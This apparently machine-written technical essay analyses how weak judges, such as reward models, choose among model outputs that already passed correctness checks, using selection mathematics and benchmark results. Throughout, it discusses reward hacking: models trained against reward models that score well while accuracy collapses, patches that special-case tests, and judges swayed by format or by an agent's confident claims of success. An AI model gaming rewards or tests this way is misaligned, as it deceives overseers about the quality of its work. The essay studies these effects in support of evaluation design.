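# Using unreliable judges only to break ties among outputs that have already passed a correctness check

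## How a weak judge comes to choose among correct outputs

Many systems built on large language models generate several outputs for one request, run an automatic check that removes the wrong ones, and then let a second, less reliable model choose among the rest. This choice is a tie-break because all the remaining outputs passed the check. Developers break ties this way when they pick an answer to show a user, set rewards during training, or decide which outputs a later model should learn from.

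Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, makes sixteen attempts to fix a bug. Each attempt produces a patch (a set of changes to the code), and all sixteen patches pass the same tests, but only one can be applied. One patch might fix the bug in four lines while another rewrites half a module, and a few may contain a special case that satisfies the tests without fixing the bug. The test results don't distinguish between the patches, so a second model reads them and picks one.

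Tests often leave this much undecided. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that, on most problems, fewer than 20% of model-written tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from incorrect ones.

### Filters, judges and ties

A correctness filter, or filter, is a check that accepts or rejects an output. Examples include unit tests, programs that compare a final answer with a known one, and proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal proof. The outputs for one prompt that pass the filter make up the approved pool. A judge is anything that scores or compares outputs but cannot establish that they are correct. It may be a reward model (a model trained to give an output a numerical score), a language model prompted to say which answer is better, or a confidence score. Some judges score each output separately, and others compare outputs two at a time. The survey *Agentic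 Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off for code between separate scoring, which takes little compute but requires scores that are comparable across patches, and comparison, which avoids that requirement but takes more model calls.

Filters can also accept a wrong output. Such a false pass enters the approved pool on the same terms as every other output. How often this happens varies widely. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to grade automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the right ones. A reward model accepted 46% of the wrong answers with a lenient cut-off and 18% with a strict one. These error rates are a good reason not to let a reward model decide which outputs pass.

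Ties are common because a filter returns only pass or fail. If a proof checker accepts two proofs, its result doesn't show which of them a mathematician could read. Sampling many outputs makes ties more frequent. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, sixteen attempts produce at least two passing outputs about 86% of the time. If it solves the problem nine times in ten, all sixteen pass in roughly one case in five, and the filter then doesn't narrow the choice at all.

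Most selection uses best-of-N or rejection sampling. In best-of-N, the system samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, it samples many outputs, discards those that fail a criterion, and uses the rest, often as training data. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to update the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

All of these create a risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or selection without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In one example, Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check mathematics problems with a reward model as the only source of reward. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard test set fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100 and close to zero by step 150. Training with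 the same reward model on problems that a program could check caused no such collapse. Neither run filtered outputs for correctness before the reward model scored them, whereas the arrangement discussed here does.

### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models learn from comparisons. In the standard recipe, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or an automatic signal. The model learns to give every answer a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired contests, turns two such numbers into a probability:

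P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of noisy choice. A person perceives each answer's worth plus a random error, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. When two answers are worth the same to someone, that person therefore picks each of them half the time.

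Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Equally good answers cause trouble here because conventional preference data contain no ties, as Liu, Ge and Zhu point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), and the labeller has to prefer one answer. If a pair of equally good answers appears only once, its loss is 0.69 when their scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher and 0.13 when it scores two points higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so that pair always favours a larger gap.

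The formula allows two answers to have equal scores. If a hundred labellers split evenly over a pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores is zero, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that an analyst can count a tie as half a win and half a loss. Liu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, equally good answers get equal scores if labellers toss a coin to choose between them. Actual reward models learn from limited data, and they almost never give two different texts exactly the same decimal score. So in practice a reward model will score one of two equally good answers higher, and a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring answer will choose it whether the lead is 0.001 or three.

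Some researchers have changed the formula to allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, the probability that A beats B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)), with θ at least 1. The probability that B beats A has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When the scores are equal, a tie has probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) sets θ to 3, so equally matched answers tie half the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the plain formula often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of clips that people had judged tied, while a tie-aware version clusters those gaps near zero. This helps, but a small gap still produces a winner unless the designer adds a rule to choose at random when scores are close.

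A further difficulty arises when the training pairs never set one correct answer against another. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a reward model trained on mathematics problems with six sampled answers each. The team marked each answer right or wrong by its final result, dropped every problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, and paired the right answers with the wrong ones, so a problem with k right answers yields k(6 − k) pairs. The team then used this model to rank right answers, though it had not been trained to compare them. The ranking may well still carry information, since a right result reached by faulty steps probably resembles a wrong answer more than a sound one does.

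### Hard gates, bounded bonuses and weighted sums

The simplest way to combine a filter with a judge is to discard every output that fails the filter and have the judge rank the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) describes doing this for a coding benchmark by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that break the visible regression tests (tests that the existing code already passes), and using an internal scoring model to select from the remainder. ByteDance also excluded patches that failed regression tests before a language model chose among the rest.

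In training, the correctness check is often a multiplication. *StructReward* (2026) multiplies its score for the reasoning steps by 1 if the final answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so the score distinguishes only among outputs with the right answer. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sorts outputs instead. It ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, groups the correct answers into coarse bands by length, puts the shorter answers first, and uses the reward model only to order answers within a band.

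A bounded bonus keeps every output but limits how much the judge can add. The Qwen team's reward is

r = σ(0.5 × r_m) + (r_v − 1)

where r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because σ stays between 0 and 1, right answers always land between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. A right answer that the reward model dislikes, with r_m = −4, gets 0.12. A wrong answer that it likes very much, with r_m = 6, gets −0.05. Jain and colleagues do something comparable when they add a judge score between 0 and 1 to the number of tests passed, and Tao and colleagues confine the judge's scores to separate bands for accepted and rejected outputs. A bounded bonus usually ranks the failures too, which matters in training, where an update can learn from the better of two wrong answers.

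With a weighted sum, whether a correct output always beats an incorrect one depends on the weights and the range of the judge's scores. Suppose the total is half the filter's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) plus half the judge's score. An output that passes and gets 0.2 from the judge totals 0.6, so it loses to one that fails but gets 1.5, which totals 0.75. A careful designer can rule out such reversals. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds up credit for well-formed output, working code, passed unit tests and several other things. Its weights guarantee at least 1.60 to a correct answer in a valid format. An incorrect answer keeps only a quarter of its credit for the process, which by the same weights caps it at about 0.78. Without that reduction the cap would be 2.80, and an incorrect answer with enough process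 credit could outscore a correct one.

Only the hard gate and the bounded bonus count as tie-breaking, along with any sum whose weights make it a bounded bonus. Evidence on the unprotected sum is mostly discouraging. Tao and colleagues tried three weightings of rule and reward model on easily checked problems and got average scores between 55.9 and 58.7. The filter alone had scored 58.3, so the judge added at most 0.4 points. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared adding with multiplying, using a second score that measures how closely an output resembles human work. On a coding task where models easily learned to cheat the filter, adding still rewarded cheating solutions, while multiplying cut their reward to zero once the second score detected them. On a bug-fixing task the choice made little difference. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook of failed training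 runs, likewise recommends making a multi-component reward depend on correctness when a model has learned to hack it.

Some working systems let the judge do more than break ties. Jain and colleagues keep only the patches that the judge rates highest before applying the test counts, and *LatentSift* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses both judge scores and test results to narrow down the candidates. In systems like these, the judge can remove a correct patch that the tests would have accepted.

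### Random error and systematic bias

How much harm a weak judge can do inside the approved pool depends on the way in which it is weak. Residual quality is the real difference in merit that remains among outputs that passed, such as a clearer explanation or a smaller and safer patch. A surface feature is a property like length, formatting or tone that can vary without changing an output's merit. One can write a judge's score, roughly, as

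score = residual quality + bias × surface feature + random error

Random error favours the long answer on one prompt and the short one on the next. A judge whose scores contain nothing else amounts to a random tie-break, which picks an output from the approved pool at random. Any judge has to beat that baseline to be worth running. Systematic bias pushes the choice the same way every time, so its effects add up across prompts.

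Liu and colleagues give examples that look like random error, using ten reward models that another group had trained on the same preference data. In one example, someone wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies only asked what kind of running or programme the person had in mind. The average gap between the replies' scores was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. Any one of the models would have scored one reply higher, but which reply depended largely on the model used. However, Liu and colleagues chose these examples for their small average gap. A bias that all ten models had learned from the shared data would also not show up as disagreement.

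Bias is easier to see in the judge that Jain and colleagues trained on coding agents' work. It read both the final patch and the agent's running commentary. In one case it approved an incorrect patch, and its attention was highest on passages in which the agent announced that the fix worked. When the researchers removed everything except the patch, however, the share of problems on which the judge selected a correct patch fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Commentary can therefore help on average and still mislead the judge when an agent is confidently wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that judges that do not run the code can similarly respond to style over function. *From Absolute to Relative* uses length bands because reward models tend to favour wordy answers.

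Both kinds of error are assumed to be accidental, meaning the judge has no aim of its own in choosing one output over another.

### The case for tie-breaking and the worry about it

Developers who use a gate defend it by pointing to what it stops the judge from doing. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives a bonus to outputs whose effect on training resembles that of an expert's solution, but only if the answer passes. Its stated reason is that an incorrect answer then can't earn the bonus, however close the resemblance, so a model gains nothing by imitating the pattern without solving the problem. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) count their extra scores only above a threshold of accuracy, to stop noisy rewards from pulling the model away from the right answer. If the filter is sound, the worst a judge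 can do is pick the least good of several correct outputs, which a random tie-break could also have done.

Once every candidate has passed, the judge decides everything that the filter does not measure. For the sixteen patches, that includes whether a colleague can read the code, how much of the project the change touches, and whether it opens a security hole. The judge also decides whether to keep a wrong patch that the filter missed. A single poor choice may do little harm. But if the judge is biased and its choices become rewards or training data, the next model will produce more of whatever the judge favoured, and the filter will not detect the change because it does not measure that property.

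How justified the worry is depends on how much the outputs that pass a typical correctness check still differ in quality, and how much of that difference judges can detect. The mathematics of picking the highest of N scores gives predictions for both kinds of error, and benchmarks of equally good answers test judges directly. Experiments in selection and training can compare a judge's choices with random ones, including when a model judges its own outputs. Companies' accounts of deployed systems add evidence from large-scale use, usually with fewer controls.

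## What the mathematics of selection predicts

The effect of a tie-break depends on how many outputs passed the correctness check and how the judge's scores relate to quality. Given some assumptions about the scores, we can use probability theory to estimate this effect. The rough equation above, which treats a score as the sum of quality, bias and error, is enough to start with.

### A linear model of the judge

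Suppose M outputs for one prompt have passed the filter, and write the judge's score for each of them as

S = a·q + b·f + e

where q is residual quality, f is a surface feature and e is noise. The model measures q and f in standard deviations from their averages, so each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It also assumes that q, f and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Setting the variance of the noise to 1 − a² − b² gives S a variance of 1. In these units a is the correlation between the judge's score and quality, and b is the correlation between the score and the feature.

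The judge keeps the output with the highest S. Each score is a draw from a standard normal distribution, so the winning score averages m(M), the expected maximum of M such draws. This is 0.56 for two outputs, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 3.24 for a thousand. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyses best-of-N with normally distributed rewards, gives √(2 ln M) as an upper bound on m(M). The bound grows slowly, and going from sixteen outputs to a thousand less than doubles the average winning score.

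The step from score to quality uses a standard property of normal variables. Quality and score have covariance a, because f and e are independent of q. When two normal variables both have variance 1, the expected value of one is their covariance times the value of the other, so an output with score s has an expected quality of a·s. Averaging over the winning scores gives

expected quality of the pick = a·m(M)

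expected feature of the pick = b·m(M)

A random tie-break gives 0 for both.

If a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6 chooses from a pool of sixteen, its picks are on average 0.53 standard deviations better than the pool and 1.06 standard deviations higher on the feature. If the feature is length, and the approved answers average 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with a standard deviation of 100, the picks average about 406 tokens.

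A perfect judge's picks would average 1.77 standard deviations above the pool's mean quality, and this judge achieves 30% of that gain. About 29% of its picks are of below-average quality, compared with half under a random tie-break. But its selections shift average length twice as much as average quality, measured in standard deviations.

If a and b are both 0, then S = e. Each of the M outputs is equally likely to have the largest e, so the judge breaks the tie at random. This is true whether or not the noise follows a bell curve, provided it is independent and has the same distribution for every output.

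A judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0 gains the same 0.53 in quality as the biased judge, since the gain depends only on a. Under these assumptions, a surface bias affects only the feature, not the quality, of a single choice. The quality and feature shifts stay in the ratio a to b for any pool size, so adding candidates to the biased judge's pool makes its picks better and longer, with length always shifting twice as much as quality.

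M counts only approved outputs. If four of a model's sixteen attempts pass, the same judge raises quality by 0.31 standard deviations and length by 62 tokens. The judge therefore has the most influence on easy prompts, where nearly every output passes, and none on prompts where only one does.

### What right-or-wrong accuracy leaves out

A judge's success at scoring right answers above wrong ones, which developers often test, is weak evidence that it can break ties between right answers. Suppose right answers score two points higher than wrong ones on average, and every score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then ranks a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. But once the correctness check has removed the wrong answers, the remaining answers all have the same two-point advantage, and the judge does no better than chance at choosing between them. A university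 has the same problem when it checks how well an entrance exam predicts grades but has grades only for the students it admitted.

A judge with a = 0.3 would pick the better of two right answers about 60% of the time (the formula is 1/2 + arcsin(a)/π). That figure would be the same whether the judge's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones was 65% or 99%.

Scores from a working system suggest how much variation a filter can remove. In *UniScale* (2026), a study of how to divide computing effort among models and samples, a verifier's scores averaged 0.88 for right answers (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.60 for wrong ones (standard deviation 0.29). If half the answers were right, discarding the wrong ones would remove more than half of the variance in scores. The remaining scores cluster near 1, and some of their spread presumably reflects differences between questions, which don't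 help in choosing among answers to the same question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar loss by removing the differences between prompts. A GPT-5 judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference quality scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement came from which prompts tended to get good answers.

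Choosing the output the judge scored highest captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection. In the linear model this share equals a, which gives a prediction of 27%, somewhat high but roughly right. Ties may explain part of the gap, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. Landesberg also had the same judge compare the two answers directly, on a separate set of 7,000 pairs that included 500 easy ones, and the captured share rose from 21% to 61%.

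Judges also tend to be less accurate on pools than on pairs, because the best output in a pool has to outscore every rival. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified run over four to seven flawed alternatives than over one.

### When the filter accepts wrong answers

The analysis so far assumes that every approved output is correct, but few filters are that reliable. Whether an approved output counts as a false pass also depends on what the designer means by correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, points out that a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false pass if the aim is valid reasoning.

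Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are correct. The correctness check passes all 200, along with 5% of the 800 wrong ones. Of the 240 outputs that pass, 40 are wrong, so breaking ties at random returns a wrong output 16.7% of the time.

Now add a judge that picks only among outputs that look polished. If 60% of the false passes and 20% of the right outputs look polished, it chooses among 24 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, and the error rate rises to 37.5%. With the two percentages reversed, it chooses among 8 wrong outputs and 120 right ones, and the error rate falls to 6.3%. The filter is the same in both cases. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

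odds that the pick is wrong = odds that an approved output is wrong × (share of false passes the judge favours / share of right outputs it favours)

In the example, the odds of a false pass start at 1 to 5. A judge three times as likely to favour a false pass as a correct output raises them to 3 to 5, and a judge three times as likely to favour a correct output lowers them to 1 to 15.

The difficulty of the prompt matters as much as the judge. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are right, the same filter accepts 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the approved pool is wrong before any judging. The harmful judge would raise that share to 88%, and the helpful one would lower it to 45%. A judge can therefore do the most good or harm on the prompts where developers have the least reason to trust a pass.

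The polished look is a yes-or-no property, whereas a judge that keeps the top score becomes more selective as the pool grows. The spread of scores then matters as well as their average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, right answers have the higher average μ, and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ. Right answers tend to win in small pools, and wrong ones eventually win in large pools. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

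n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

The estimate is very sensitive to the spread. With averages one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is nearly 3,000.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had a higher average score, but wrong ones often had a larger variance. These candidates were unfiltered, and a filter helps by making wrong answers rarer. If the equation is adjusted for the proportions of right and wrong answers, again with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossover is at about 15 outputs when the two are equally common and above 500 when only a sixth are wrong. Both figures are rough, and false passes may not score like ordinary wrong answers, since they have already passed one check.

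### A limit on how far selection moves the outputs

Selection can only reweight what the model already produces. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the selected outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-N it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula for the divergence can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score, with rank u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Ordinary sampling is uniform over u, and the best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which equals log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 0.64 for four outputs, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.91 for a thousand.

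The calculation is exact only when no single output has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that otherwise the formula is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can level off while the formula keeps growing. If the model produces the top-scoring output a tenth of the time, the divergence levels off at log 10, or 2.3, however large N becomes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way and extends it to other measures of divergence.

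For a tie-break, M replaces N and the baseline is a random approved output. The filter also causes a shift, equal to the logarithm of 1 over the pass rate. The two shifts add if the system keeps sampling until M outputs pass.

The bound does limit how far selection can shift normally distributed properties. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that selection can raise a reward with this distribution by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, and the same argument works for other such properties. With sixteen approved outputs, the cap is 1.92 standard deviations, or 192 tokens in the length example. A judge selecting purely for length would raise it by 177 tokens.

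Best-of-n is also unlikely to find a rare exploit when the pool is small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n returns only what the model has sampled, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws. An exploit that makes up one in 1,000 approved outputs appears in a pool of 16 only 1.6% of the time, but in a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

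A small divergence doesn't protect against a common flaw. If a fifth of approved patches contain some undesirable shortcut, a pool of sixteen includes at least one of them 97% of the time. A judge that ranks patches with the shortcut first can raise its frequency among the picks from 20% to 97% without breaching the bound. The limit is 1.84 whether the judge ranks by quality alone or by length alone. The bound also covers only one round of selection, because training a model on the picks and then selecting again starts from a new baseline.

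### When more selection lowers quality

In the linear model, a judge with any positive correlation with quality keeps improving the picks as the pool grows, but experimental results have contradicted this prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of a reward model's score rising while the true objective falls.

Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then picked the best of n answers by the smaller model's score and looked up the gold score of each pick.

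With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run that went up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their curves bent downwards later. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed much more divergence for a comparable improvement.

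The linear model accounts for the first term. In large pools both m(M) and d grow roughly with √(log M), so a gain of a·m(M) is close to a straight line in d, with no β. Gao and colleagues make a closely related argument. If the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected true reward = score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

with everything measured from its average. The true reward falls short of the score, but it always rises with it. The decline must therefore have another cause, and they attribute most of it to answers unlike those on which the reward model trained. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and selection then pushes answers past the point where length helps.

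The linear model reproduces this if we change an output's overall merit to q − 0.3·f², so that answers lose merit as their length moves away from the average in either direction. We keep a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. The last column below gives the change in merit compared with a random tie-break.

| Approved outputs | Gain in q | Average length of pick | Change in merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 362 tokens | +0.25 |
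| 16 | 0.53 | 406 tokens | +0.27 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 450 tokens | +0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 494 tokens | −0.07 |

Merit peaks at about ten outputs. The gain in q grows with m(M) and the penalty grows roughly with the square of m(M), so merit has the same form as d(α − βd). The coefficient 0.3 is invented, and a smaller one would move the peak to a larger pool. But the example shows that a tie-break can become worse than choosing at random even when every candidate is correct and the judge has a real, constant ability to recognise q.

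The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad and colleagues have since repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that when N is tuned for each reward model, the best gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the linear model. They looked at the peak of each curve, so their result is compatible with a decline at larger N.

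In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the judge has often overrated the output it scores highest. They argue that as N grows, true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

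Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*, in which the best-of-N curve has no more turns than the curve relating average quality to score rank. If quality rises, falls and rises again with rank, the best-of-N curve can turn twice. The title of the 2025 theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", also overstates the result, because steady improvement is one of the four outcomes.

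Khalaf and colleagues tested how little judge error is enough to make choosing the highest score harmful. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the true reward equal to the judge's score except among the top scorers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When the error affected only the top 5% of responses, always choosing the highest score was already harmful at around 50 samples, and a less greedy rule did about 10% better. Larger pools are more likely to include a response from that top 5%, so the winner comes from it in about 19% of pools of four, 56% of pools of sixteen and 92% of pools of fifty. In a second experiment, with reward models trained on another model's preferences, true reward rose and then fell in some runs, and in others the judge's scores conflicted with true reward from the start.

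None of these experiments filtered for correctness first, so some of the lost reward may reflect wrong answers that a filter would have removed. A sound filter stops correctness from falling, but it doesn't prevent the same rise and fall in other aspects of quality.

### Assumptions that real judges break

Quality and surface features are rarely independent. If their correlation within the approved pool is ρ, the score's covariance with quality is a + bρ instead of a. For the judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, selection lowers quality when ρ is below −0.5. This might happen with patches if the judge scores long ones higher and long ones tend to change code unnecessarily. When ρ is positive, the bias helps, because longer patches then tend to be better. Measured style biases therefore do not by themselves show that a judge is choosing badly.

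The mathematical model also assumes that the outputs are independent draws. Sixteen attempts by one language model often share an approach, and sometimes most of their text, so the pool may vary much less than its size suggests. The shifts are measured in standard deviations of that pool, so neither a good judge nor a biased one can change much when the pool varies little. For example, if the lengths of the approved answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of only 20 tokens, a shift of 1.06 standard deviations adds about 21 tokens.

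Normal noise is also a favourable assumption. Gui and colleagues compared kinds of noise when true quality has an upper limit and the noise is independent of quality. Adding candidates keeps helping with normal noise, but the benefit levels off with Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common still, a very high score eventually becomes almost useless as evidence of quality, and selection approaches a random choice.

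For selection to do worse than random, a further condition is needed, such as a judge whose errors are largest on the worst outputs. In one of their simulations of this kind, the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly even though larger pools made the final pick worse. Accuracy averaged over all pairs is a poor guide to accuracy at the top of the ranking, which decides almost every selection from a large pool. With 64 candidates, the highest score is above the 99th percentile about half the time.

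These failures seem to be uncommon in real reward models, and concentrated in code. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, again using unfiltered candidates. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems, the top eighth of the ranking was less accurate than a random choice. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy even with two candidates, so keeping pools small would not have prevented the harm. Starling-7B lost 16.5 points, InternLM2-7B 17.1 and Nemotron-340B 7.6.

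Soft selection, one proposed remedy, picks an output with a probability that rises with its score instead of always taking the top one. In the linear model it can't correct a bias, because any rule that uses only scores changes quality and the feature in the ratio a to b. A softer rule therefore reduces the gain in quality and the change in the feature by the same proportion, and the softest rule is a random tie-break. Soft selection helps when the highest scores are misleading, as in the experiment with the top 5%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The benefit was modest, and no single degree of softness was best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error.

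## Tests of judges on equally good answers

A judge is more likely to pick answers for their length or formatting when its scores respond strongly to those features and weakly to merit. Some researchers measure this by giving judges several equally correct answers, and others by giving them two versions of one answer in different styles. Few of these tests filter for correctness first, but their answers are closer to a pool that has passed a correctness check than the usual pairs of right and wrong answers are.

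### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, includes a set called Ties. The researchers wrote its 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models, and each prompt has many correct answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer and give them similar scores.

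The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. A model passes the first if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. It passes the second if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Malik and colleagues included the second test with reinforcement learning in mind, where the reward for being correct should outweigh any pressure to keep giving the same correct answer.

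The 21 leading models in their 2025 results scored between 67.2 and 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average over the whole benchmark but came tenth on Ties, with 81.2. Training data can greatly affect the score. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. The same combination helped a model built on Tulu 8B SFT much less, and that model scored 60.6.

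A high Ties score doesn't make a model a neutral tie-breaker. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, the other six colours between 4.2 and 4.9, and the best wrong answer 2.0. It passes both tests, because the right answers are at least 2.2 points above the wrong ones and only 0.8 points apart. But best-of-N would still choose "red" over the next colour because of its 0.1-point lead. If all seven colours are equally common, a pool of sixteen answers contains "red" about 92% of the time, so best-of-N would return "red" about 92% of the time, compared with one time in seven if it chose at random. That is harmless for colours, but the same would happen if the reward model slightly preferred one way of structuring a patch.

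Ties also can't show whether a judge recognises residual quality, because its right answers have none. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of sixteen answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on those benchmarks, but the correlation for Ties was lower. Malik and colleagues say this is because none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skill that Ties measures.

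### The same answer in a different format

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answers that were closer to equally good because they differed only in format. They collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text or a list, removed the pattern, and had judges compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern and counted a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time. The table gives the actual percentages for GPT-4 Turbo and three open reward models.

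| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

All four judges favoured bold text, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the version with emojis and FsfairX usually chose the one without, so a developer who replaced one with the other would unintentionally change how the selected answers look. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than the original but a stronger preference for lists.

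These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A reward model that added 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text would always choose the bold version of two otherwise identical answers, but the bonus would rarely decide between answers that differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content, so some format effects are clearly larger than that.

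Very little training data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example containing bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it was 77.5%. Bold text needed more examples to have a large effect. The model chose the bold version 61% of the time at the smallest share of added pairs and 88% at 0.7%.

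Best-of-n selection then exploited these preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. Favoring a format is even easier in a tie-break, because a pool of sixteen approved answers will often contain both formats already.

### Comparing judges with people

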